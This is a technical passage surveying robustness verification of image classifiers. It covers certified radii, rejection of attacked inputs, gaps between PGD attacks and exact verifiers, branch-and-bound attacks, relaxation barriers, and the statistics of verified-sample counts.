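PARADE succeeded on 193 of 194 targets. Its boxes can be much larger than a ball around an attacked image because each pixel has its own range. A ball of misclassified images must be small enough to exclude the clean image, which limits every pixel equally, whereas a box can exclude it by restricting a single pixel while the others vary widely. In practice, PARADE's boxes fix a few pixels and give most of the rest wide ranges.

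Even these boxes may be a tiny part of the original ball. At radius 0.008, a CIFAR-10 value can change by up to two grey levels, so the ball contains at least 3^3072 ≈ 10^1466 8-bit images. If the sizes in the table count 8-bit images, the largest median box covers less than 10^−892 of its ball. Such a box proves that the error is not an isolated point, but it does not measure how common errors are.

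Sampling can misrepresent such a region. Dimitrov and colleagues tested 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared MNIST digits that an earlier method had found by sampling. On average, the network misclassified 95.5% of the sampled images. They then sampled the corner of each region closest to the clean image, using a tenth of the region's width in each dimension. The network misclassified fewer than half of the samples in 14 of the 24 corners, including 9 where it misclassified none.

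### Rejecting images with a small critical radius

When a classifier is in use, the true label of an incoming image is unknown, as is whether someone has attacked it. A verifier can still check a ball around the image using the predicted label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed rejecting the image if its critical radius appears too small. They expected most successful attacks to stop close to the boundary where the label changes, and most correctly classified images to lie farther away.

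They compared correctly classified clean images, misclassified clean images and successful attacks of four kinds:

- FGSM at radius 0.1.
- FGSM at radius 0.05.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- HopSkipJump, which sees only the network's labels.

A binary search found the largest radius that a verifier could certify for each image. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 units, a complete verifier took about 11 seconds per query and an incomplete one took about a quarter of a second. The incomplete verifier's radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact values, apart from a few that were zero.

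The mean radii that the incomplete verifier certified on this network, using ten images of each kind, were:

| Images | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | 0.0227 |
| Clean, misclassified | 0.0056 |
| FGSM at 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| FGSM at 0.05 | 0.0066 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0020 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0009 |

These are lower bounds on the critical radii, and they fit the expected pattern that attacks that look for the smallest change end up closest to the boundary. FGSM always takes its full step, so it can go well past the boundary, and farther at 0.1 than at 0.05.

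Liu and colleagues then tested several rejection thresholds on a convolutional MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy. The next table uses their rejection rates to show how many images out of 100 of each kind would be verified, meaning that the system would accept them.

| Radius | Clean, correct | Clean, misclassified | FGSM at 0.1 | FGSM at 0.05 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 86 | 83 | 73 | 52 |
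| 0.004 | 100 | 72 | 58 | 43 | 23 |
| 0.006 | 100 | 51 | 38 | 13 | 11 |
| 0.008 | 98 | 34 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.010 | 97 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.014 | 87 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the system rejected 95% of the FGSM images made at radius 0.1 and all the images from the other three attacks. It also rejected 75% of the misclassified clean images and 3% of the correctly classified ones. A second, random sample gave similar rates.

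The number of certified images also depends heavily on the choice of label. At radius 0.002, the verifier certified 83 of the 100 images made with FGSM at 0.1. In all 83 cases it proved that the network's wrong prediction was stable, and the count would have been zero with the true label.

The method nearly failed against FGSM on CIFAR-10. On a ReLU network with 73.66% accuracy, the mean certified radius was 0.0017 for both correctly classified clean images and FGSM images at 0.1, and 0.0016 for FGSM images at 0.05. On a sigmoid version of the network, FGSM images at 0.1 had a larger mean radius than correctly classified clean images, 0.0029 against 0.0025. No threshold could separate the FGSM images from the clean ones well. Carlini-Wagner images were still easy to distinguish, with a mean radius of 0.0003 on the ReLU network.

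Liu and colleagues blame the networks' low accuracy. The size of the attack probably contributed too. A perturbation of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, many times the radius at which these networks' labels could be certified, so one FGSM step may move an image far into the region of a wrong class.

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar difference between datasets using CLEVER, which estimates the critical radius from sampled gradients but does not prove a bound on it. The mean estimate for clean images was 33 times as large as for FGSM images on MNIST, but only 1.4 times as large on CIFAR-10.

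### Attackers who aim farther from the boundary

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knew about the check could look for errors with a large critical radius. They thought such errors would be hard to find on an accurate network, but did not test this.

The check is guaranteed to reject any misclassified image within distance 2τ of a correctly classified clean image that it accepts, where τ is the threshold on the certified radius. If it accepted both, each would have a certified radius of at least τ, so the image halfway between them would lie in both certified balls and need two different labels, which is impossible. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses the same midpoint to prove a general result about detectors.

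With a threshold of 0.01, the guarantee covers attacks up to a distance of 0.02. FGSM at 0.05 and 0.1 is outside that range, so the high rejection rates there are only test results for attacks that did not try to evade the check. Five of the 100 FGSM images at 0.1 passed the check.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who aims for a larger critical radius. Their detector rejects an image if an iterative attack can change its label in unusually few steps. To evade it, they used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that continues until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount, κ. On MNIST, when they raised κ from 0 to 8, the average number of steps needed to change the label again rose from 1 to 43, and the CLEVER estimate rose from about zero to 0.17. The attack also had to change the image more, with the mean L2 distance from the clean image rising from 1.71 to 2.53.

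The detector still caught every MNIST attack up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. Adding a second detector for large changes brought the misses to zero. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit on the L2 distance, the attack evaded the detector at most 3% of the time. With κ = 0, it fooled the network on 72% of images, but the detector caught them all. With κ = 15 or more, it could no longer fool the network within the limit.

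This supports the idea that evading the check requires a larger change to the image, but the test was fairly weak because a lead in the scores increases the critical radius only indirectly. Zhao and colleagues dismissed a more direct attack on their detector as infeasible because the number of steps has no usable gradient, although Athalye and colleagues had already broken other defences by substituting an approximate gradient. Against Liu and colleagues' check, an attacker could use the verifier's own bounds. Certified training already adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient of such bounds. An attacker could instead adjust the image to raise the wrong class's guaranteed lead over a ball of radius 0.01.

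Liu and colleagues suggested a further test to make evasion harder. On 25 of their 34 networks, the certified radii of correct images were compatible with a normal distribution, so the system could also look for inputs that disturb this pattern. They tried this with 100 correct images, one misclassified clean image and 400 attacked ones. The system rejected all the attacked images when they arrived after the correct ones, but let through an average of 28 when the order was random. An attacker who sends one image among many ordinary ones would hardly disturb the distribution.

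Earlier detectors give further reason for caution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences of various kinds, even though the original papers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

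Tramèr offers a way to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. If a detector works against attacks up to distance ε, anyone with unlimited computing power could turn it into an ordinary classifier that is robust to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, they would search within ε/2 for one that it accepts and use that label. The claimed results of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance.

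Liu and colleagues' MNIST results pass this check. The network's 1.4% error rate, the 3% of correct images rejected and the 5% of FGSM images accepted add up to a total error of at most 9.4% at radius 0.1, which implies a classifier with at least 90.6% accuracy at radius 0.05. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) had already reported certified accuracy of more than 94.2% at radius 0.1. The claim is therefore plausible, but the 5% comes from FGSM alone, and a stronger attack could raise it.

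Wong and Kolter also describe a check that is guaranteed to flag every successful attack within radius ε. They try to verify the predicted label of each incoming image at ε. Verification always fails for a successful attack, however the attacker chose it, because the attacked image has a critical radius below ε. The check also flags any clean image that the verifier cannot certify at ε, so it is practical only for networks that a verifier can certify at ε on most clean images, usually as a result of certified training. An accepted label can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the clean image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds a similar check into the network as an extra class for inputs that the network cannot certify.

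Tramèr found that letting a certified defence reject images roughly doubles the radius it can handle. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% at 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, counting an attacked image as handled if the detector rejected it or labelled it correctly.

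## What attacks miss when the exact answer is known

On a network that a complete verifier can handle, researchers know whether each test image has an adversarial example, so they can count how many an attack missed. They can also compare the critical radius, which the verifier finds, with the distance to the attack's closest adversarial example, which is never smaller. These comparisons show how much of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from weak attacks and how much from loose proofs.

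### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (originally titled "Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples"), compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with Reluplex. The attack takes a chosen wrong label and minimises

distance from the clean image + c · (amount by which the chosen class trails the leading one),

where the constant c sets the balance between the two goals. The team ran it on ten MNIST digits with each of the nine wrong labels, 90 searches in all.

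Each search started with zero as the lower limit and the distance that the attack reached as the upper limit. Reluplex then checked the radius halfway between them. If the ball of that radius contained an image with the chosen label, that image's distance became the new upper limit. If not, the halfway radius became the new lower limit. The search stopped when the limits were less than 0.001 apart, which takes about six queries from a starting distance of 0.042.

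Reluplex could handle only very small networks. The network in this study had 24 hidden units in each layer and an accuracy of 97%. The team also tested a copy they had trained adversarially with PGD. The table covers the searches that finished in time.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, true minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
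| Adversarial training, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentages of the individual searches, so it differs from the ratio of the two means. Only six searches finished for the L1 norm on the conventional network, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

The attack was much less accurate on some images than on average. In many searches, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the difference was between 21% and 47%, depending on the label. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first pointed away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack ended in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack a small step towards the nearest example, it converged there. Random starting steps did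 not help much, probably because a random direction among 784 pixels rarely points the right way.

The 11.6% mean improvement may not hold for the searches that ran out of time. On the conventional network, the attack's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 searches but 0.042 over the finished ones, so Reluplex mostly finished where an adversarial example was close. Using the best example found before the time limit wherever the minimum is unknown gives a mean improvement of 6.0% over all 90 searches, and the true figure must be at least that high.

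The exact distances also made it possible to test adversarial training without relying on an attack. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the mean minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3, because it overestimated the distance by a similar percentage on both networks. Gradient masking therefore cannot explain the improvement. In 7 of the 35 searches, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%.

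An error in distance affects accuracy under attack only for images whose critical radius is slightly below ε. Suppose an attack always overestimates the critical radius by 12%. At ε = 0.1, it misses images with critical radii between 0.1/1.12 ≈ 0.089 and 0.1 and finds an adversarial example for every image with a smaller critical radius. If few images fall in that range, accuracy under attack is almost exact even though every distance is 12% too large.

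### Exact error rates

Tjeng and colleagues used their mixed-integer verifier to count the images that attacks missed. For several networks, it determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. They reported errors instead of accuracies, so the error under attack is a lower bound on the true error, and a certificate gives an upper bound. The table shows the results, in percent, for the four networks that share the same small convolutional architecture.

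| Radius | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Upper limit from earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 |

Before the exact results, PGD and Wong and Kolter's earlier certificate showed only that the true error at radius 0.1 was between 4.11% and 5.82%, a gap of 1.71 percentage points. PGD had missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of the images, and the certificate had failed to cover another 1.44% that were robust. PGD's misses therefore made up 16% of the gap.

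| Radius | Gap (points) | Missed by PGD (points) | Robust but not certified (points) | PGD's share of the gap | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.14 | 6.82 | 14% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 12.33 | 3.09 | 9.24 | 25% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 23.27 | 9.76 | 13.51 | 42% | 43% |

The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. PGD failed to find an adversarial example for about one in ten of the vulnerable images at 0.1 and more than four in ten at 0.4.

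Each row is a different network trained for its own radius, so the tables do not show how one network's results change as the radius grows. Training for a radius of 0.4 also produced a much less accurate classifier. All four networks came from certified training that used the same bound as the later certificate, which makes the certificate look better than it would on most networks. For a fully connected network with adversarial training, tested at a radius of 0.1, the error was 9.03% under PGD, the exact error was 9.74%, and an earlier certificate gave an upper bound of 15.41%. The errors PGD missed made up only 11% of the gap between the PGD result and the certified bound.

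On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues ran out of time on some images, so it could only place the true error between 49.84% and 50.20%. PGD had given an error of 48.23%, and the earlier certificate had allowed up to 53.59%. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later settled every image. Of the 6,086 images that the network classified correctly, 5,015 were robust and 1,071 were vulnerable, which makes the exact error 49.85%. The original PGD run had missed 162 of the vulnerable images, or 15%, and these misses account for 30% of the gap between the PGD error and the earlier certificate's bound.

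Zhang and colleagues also determined whether an adversarial example exists within 8/255 for all but one image on Tjeng and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network. The network's true error at that radius is therefore 77.56% or 77.57%. The original PGD attack gave 76.52% and the earlier upper bound was 78.52%, so adversarial examples that PGD missed account for about half of the two-point gap.

These errors came from weak PGD runs, and stronger gradient-based attacks avoided nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues combined AutoAttack with two versions of PGD that targeted each wrong class in turn, taking 1,000 steps from each of 500 random starts. At 2/255, the three attacks together found adversarial examples for all 1,071 vulnerable images. On the larger network, they missed at most one vulnerable image.

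A complete verifier can do worse than an attack if it runs out of time. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test at radius 0.1 with the free solver GLPK instead of the commercial solver Gurobi. The verifier timed out on almost 4% of the images and bounded the error between 3.50% and 7.30%. The lower bound was below the 4.11% that PGD had already established.

### Why PGD misses images near the limit

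Tjeng and colleagues also examined which images PGD missed. They grouped the vulnerable images by critical radius, in steps of 0.01, and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the critical radius was small, but on all four networks its success rate fell sharply as the critical radius approached ε.

Tjeng and colleagues explain this with basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it, so PGD succeeds if its random start lies in the basin of some adversarial example. In the earlier one-pixel example, the basin took up 30% of the ball. They reason that if the nearest adversarial example is close to the centre, more of the ball is misclassified and the basins are probably larger. If the critical radius is almost ε, the misclassified images may occupy only a tiny part of the ball near its surface.

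The shape of the loss matters as well as the size of the misclassified region. If the margin is linear and there is only one rival class, PGD reaches the adversarial examples from any starting point, given enough steps, however few there are. A small misclassified region becomes hard to find only when the loss has other local maxima that attract the search. The comparison between networks also suggests that the loss's shape plays a role. Among images with the same critical radius, well below ε, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger radii, even though a larger ball around such an image should, if anything, contain more misclassified inputs.

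Random restarts help if the basins are not too small. If the basins fill 1% of the ball, there is a 0.7% chance that 500 independent starts all miss them, but if they fill 0.1%, the chance is 61%. An attack with hundreds of restarts can therefore find many examples that one run misses, but it will probably miss those with the smallest basins.

When PGD finds no adversarial example within ε, that is better evidence that the critical radius is not far below ε than that it is above ε. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below ε. The network would look robust under PGD at ε but still be vulnerable.

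### Searching over ReLU states

A different kind of attack searches the network's linear regions. In each region, every ReLU is fixed on or off, so finding the lowest margin is a linear program with no misleading local minima. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, searched regions this way for the closest adversarial example. They argued that defences that interfere with gradients would be less effective against this attack.

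The difficulty is choosing among the regions, since a network with n unstable ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Zhang and colleagues use a verifier's bounds to choose. Their method, BaB-Attack, works as follows:

1. Run PGD many times and keep the near misses, the images in the ball with the smallest positive margins. Record which ReLUs are on for each.
2. Split on eight ReLUs at once, which gives 256 cases, and calculate a lower bound on the margin in each. Discard any case with a positive bound, because it contains no adversarial example.
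3. Choose some of the remaining cases at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and split them again.
4. Pass the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver. To make its task smaller, fix every ReLU that was in the same state for all the near misses.
5. In parallel, take individual near misses and let the solver change only the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree.

In step 3, the probability of choosing a case with bound b is proportional to exp(−0.1b), so a case with a bound of −10 is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with a bound of −1.

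Verifiers also use branch and bound, but they usually split the case with the worst bound next, which produces many cases with only a few ReLUs fixed. This suits a proof, which has to rule out every case. An attack needs only one case that contains an adversarial example, so BaB-Attack fixes many ReLUs in a few promising cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on six networks where the three strong attacks and α,β-CROWN had left images undecided. They gave BaB-Attack and a mixed-integer solver up to an hour per undecided image. The table gives the number of images, out of 10,000 for each network.

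| Network | Radius | Broken by strong attacks | Verified | Undecided | Then broken by solver | Then broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
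| CIFAR-10 4 | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 undecided images, or just under 3%. Accuracy under attack fell by at most 0.32 percentage points on any network. Where both methods succeeded on MNIST 2, BaB-Attack took an average of 167 seconds per successful attack, compared with 2,210 for the solver.

Other attacks that search over pixels broke few of these images. Square Attack broke seven when run with more queries than it normally uses in AutoAttack. FAB and MI-FGSM broke none, and a version of AutoAttack that uses more computation broke two.

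Most of the additional successes came from searching around near misses. On MNIST 2, choosing cases at random gave 4 successes, and choosing them by their bounds gave 6. Fixing the ReLUs that the near misses had in common raised this to 10. Choosing cases by their bounds and also searching around individual near misses gave 31, and the full method gave 32. PGD had often come close to an adversarial example without finding the right combination of ReLU states.

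On MNIST 2, the strong attacks missed at least 32 of 2,303 vulnerable images, or 1.4%. If all 616 undecided images were vulnerable, they missed 616 of 2,887, or 21%. BaB-Attack's low success rate might mean that most of the other 584 are robust, but failing to break an image in an hour of searching does not prove it. On the images that no attack broke, BaB-Attack generally found lower margins than the other attacks did, so those attacks had not found the worst image in the ball.

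### How far the proofs fall short

In the exact MNIST results, loose certificates caused more of the gap than missed adversarial examples did. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much a tighter certificate of the same kind could help. Most fast verifiers at the time approximated each ReLU separately with linear inequalities. The tightest such approximation is the triangle around the ReLU's graph, and CROWN-type linear bounds use only part of it.

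The two-pixel network from the section on verifiers shows why even the full triangle can fail. Its margin is 0.25 minus the outputs of two ReLUs, whose inputs both range from −2ε to 2ε. The two outputs never add up to more than 2ε, so the critical radius is 0.25/2 = 0.125. The triangles allow a sum of 3ε because they let each ReLU reach its upper line independently of the other. No choice of lines for the individual ReLUs can therefore prove robustness beyond 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083, which is two-thirds of the critical radius.

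Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years calculating the best such bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of various sizes, some trained conventionally and some robustly. This bound was only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's faster one. PGD's upper limit on the critical radius was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the lower limit from the proof. Salman's team also proved that the dual form of the problem, which several verifiers used, cannot give a tighter bound.

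The ratio between the radius an attack finds and the radius a proof certifies does not show which is further from the critical radius. But if PGD overshot by the 12% that Carlini and colleagues measured for their attack, the critical radius would still be about 1.3 to 4.5 times the certified one, and most of the gap would come from the proofs. Consistent with this, the best incomplete verifier certified less than half the true distance on the small networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances.

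The barrier applies only to methods that approximate each ReLU separately and do not split the problem into cases. Branch and bound does split it, and MN-BaB also uses constraints on groups of ReLUs. By 2022, such methods had decided almost all the test images for the two CIFAR-10 networks from Tjeng and colleagues' study. They were less successful on the six networks in the BaB-Attack test, where between 0.5% and 12% of all test images remained undecided before the final searches.

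Semidefinite programming can also get past the barrier, by adding constraints on products of the units' values. These constraints let a verifier account for how units vary together. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, so the method works only on small networks. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) obtained some of the same benefit with much less computation, for perturbations with a limited L2 norm.

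Linear bounds are especially loose for an L2 ball because the verifier computes them over the L∞ box that encloses the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, they are about 55 times as far.

Consider the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the L2 ball of radius 1 around zero. Its true minimum is −1.414, where both inputs are 0.707. On the enclosing box, each ReLU has the upper line 0.5x + 0.5, which gives the lower bound

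−0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.

The minimum of this bound over the L2 ball is −1.707, but the constant −1 is larger in magnitude than necessary. ReLU(x) exceeds 0.5x by exactly |x|/2, so the two ReLUs together exceed their linear parts by (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. This excess can reach 1 in the box but only 0.707 in the ball. Replacing −1 with −0.707 gives a minimum of −1.414, which is exact.

SDP-CROWN makes this correction throughout the network, with one extra parameter per layer. Chiu and colleagues tested it on the first 200 test images of each dataset. The table gives certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD, both in percent, for four of the networks.

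| Network | Accuracy under PGD | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 36 | 29 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 52.5 | 43.5 | 6 | 17.5 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5 | 63.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 47.5 |

The Lipschitz bound is a very simple proof. It multiplies the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, which limits how far the scores can move. Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to keep this product small, so conventionally trained networks would probably give much lower certified accuracies. The gains also do not carry over to L∞ balls, where the box is the actual set of permitted inputs and linear bounds do not have this weakness.

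The fully connected network in the first row is small enough for a full semidefinite method, which took about 0.3 hours per image and certified 53%. Accuracy under PGD was 54%, so at most two of the 200 images are undecided. PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was therefore almost exact, and the gap of more than 20 points between PGD and SDP-CROWN arose almost entirely because SDP-CROWN failed to certify images that are robust. None of the other networks in the comparison was small enough for the full method.

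### Critical radii from both sides

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use verifiers to find the critical radius of each input and study how these radii are distributed. The distribution shows whether vulnerable images fail far below a given radius or just under it, which accuracy at a single radius does not show. The share of test images with a critical radius above ε is the true robust accuracy at ε, so one distribution gives the robust accuracy at every radius.

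When a verifier runs out of time, it can only narrow the critical radius to an interval. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required a lot of computation on some networks for CIFAR and for GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, which made the distributions of critical radii less precise.

Estimating the distribution of critical radii by fitting a standard curve to results from a few images would need less computation, but it may not work on adversarially trained networks, which are of most interest. For most of these networks, the critical radii did not follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. Adversarial training moved the distributions towards larger radii in most cases, on both training and test images.

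Attacks can approximate the distribution from above. Berger, Eberhardt and colleagues do this on MNIST in *Empirical Analysis of Upper Bounds for Robustness Distributions using Adversarial Attacks*. The networks and scripts are in ADA-research's public repository, *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments*. Any error in a distribution built from attacks alone overstates robustness, because no attack finds an adversarial example closer than the critical radius. Dividing every distance by an average overshoot such as 1.12 would not reliably correct this, since the overshoot in Carlini and colleagues' tests varied widely from image to image.

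## How to read a count of verified samples

Papers and software often reduce verification to the number of test images verified. MathWorks' *Verify Robustness of Deep Learning Neural Network* compares two networks of the same design on 200 images of digits at radius 0.05. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training at that radius.

| Training | Verified | Violated | Unproven |
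|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 154 | 0 | 46 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 200 |

It is tempting to conclude that the ordinary network is vulnerable on all 200 images, but the count does not show this.

### Why zero verified does not mean all vulnerable

The MATLAB function that produced these counts computes CROWN's linear bounds by default and runs no attack. An unproven image may therefore still be robust. The function is also unlikely to find a violation, because bounds alone can establish one only if they show that the network misclassifies every point in the ball. So the zeros under "violated" are not evidence that adversarial examples are rare. The table alone is consistent with 0 to 200 robust images for the ordinary network and 154 to 200 for the other.

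An attack narrows the range for the number of robust images. The MathWorks reference page for *verifyNetworkRobustness* includes an example that combines CROWN with PGD from 100 random starts. On 20 images at radius 0.01, the result is 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven, so between 4 and 7 of the images are robust. Without PGD, most or all of the 13 would have been unproven, and the range would have been about 4 to 20. A complete verifier might settle the remaining three, but the example disables it.

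The network in that example is probably a copy of the ordinary network above, since the two files have the same name. If so, most of the 200 unproven images are probably vulnerable, because an adversarial example within 0.01 is also within 0.05. The evidence for this is the 13 counterexamples, not the 200 unproven results, which a weak verifier could also have returned for a robust network.

### What the count depends on

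The share of images verified depends heavily on the radius. For the adversarially trained network, MathWorks reports 493 of 500 images verified (98.6%) at a radius of 0.01 and 38 of 500 (7.6%) at 0.1. The 154 of 200 verified at 0.05 (77%) falls between them. The text introducing the 0.1 example gives the radius as 0.01, but the code sets it to 0.1. Anyone who copied the radius from the text would report 7.6% verified at 0.01, when the correct figure is close to 99%.

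The count also depends on the verifier. The figure of 493 comes from α-CROWN, which took 257 seconds for the 500 images, while the other two come from CROWN. In Ferrari and colleagues' test of MN-BaB, the verified share ranged from 30% to 55% depending on the method.

Time limits per query range from a minute to several hours, and an image that needs longer counts as a failure. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, allows 30 minutes per query on most networks, while an earlier study allowed five hours.

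Readers also need to know which images are in the denominator. Suppose a network classifies 76 of 100 images correctly and a verifier proves 38 of them robust. The verified share is 38% of all the images but 50% of the correctly classified ones, and papers report both figures. Pooling results across radii causes a similar problem. *FocusBranch* reports 2,799 of 3,189 "candidate instances" verified, or 87.8%. The share is 99.8% when three pixels can change, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and lower for six, so the pooled figure depends on how many instances were tested at each setting.

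Finally, the count depends on the choice of images. Some researchers use the first 100 test images and others draw at random, while the organisers of VNN-COMP deliberately included many hard cases. No set of images is equally hard for every network. Bosman and colleagues compared the critical radii of the same MNIST test images on 12 networks and found an average rank correlation of only 0.39 between pairs of networks.

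### Sampling error

A count from a random sample only estimates the share for the whole test set. If a verifier proves a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction. For 54 of 100 images, that is

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/100) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points either way. The table gives ranges for several counts, using an exact binomial calculation for the two smallest shares, where the formula is unreliable.

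| Count | Verified share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 54 of 100 | 54% | 44% to 64% |
| 5,400 of 10,000 | 54% | 53% to 55% |
| 154 of 200 | 77% | 71% to 83% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |

In MathWorks' *Verify Robustness of Imported ONNX Network*, an adversarially trained network of the same design has 153 of 200 images verified at radius 0.05. That is one fewer than the other network's 154, a difference far too small to rank the two.

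These ranges are for the share of images that the verifier can prove robust, which may be lower than the share that is robust. In the example with PGD, between 4 and 7 of the 20 images were robust. If the 20 images are treated as a random sample, the range for the robust share of the whole test set runs from about 6%, the lower limit for 4 of 20, to about 59%, the upper limit for 7 of 20.

Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a verifier proves one network robust on 60 of 100 images and another on 54. If the images were separate random samples, the standard error of the six-point difference would be about 7 points. If both networks were tested on the same 100 images and the results differed on only ten, with eight verified only for the first network and two only for the second, the standard error would be about 3 points.

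### Variation between training runs

Sampling error applies to one trained network. Retraining the same design with a different random seed, which changes details such as the starting weights, can change the count much more than sampling error does.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained a four-layer network ten times on MNIST, each time with a different seed. They used ordinary training, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per query. They repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars, which the network had to sort by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 0.057 percentage points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. The verified shares varied far more:

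| Dataset | Radius | Mean verified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
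| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, because the standard error for 100 images is only about 5 points and all ten networks were tested on the same images.

The comparison with accuracy makes the result look more extreme than it is. Le and Cao stopped each training run once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, so the accuracies were close together by design. The runs may also have differed in length, which could affect robustness. The MNIST radii are also in a range where the verified share drops steeply, by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in radius. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the radius that a typical image can tolerate, or about one-seventh of 0.007.

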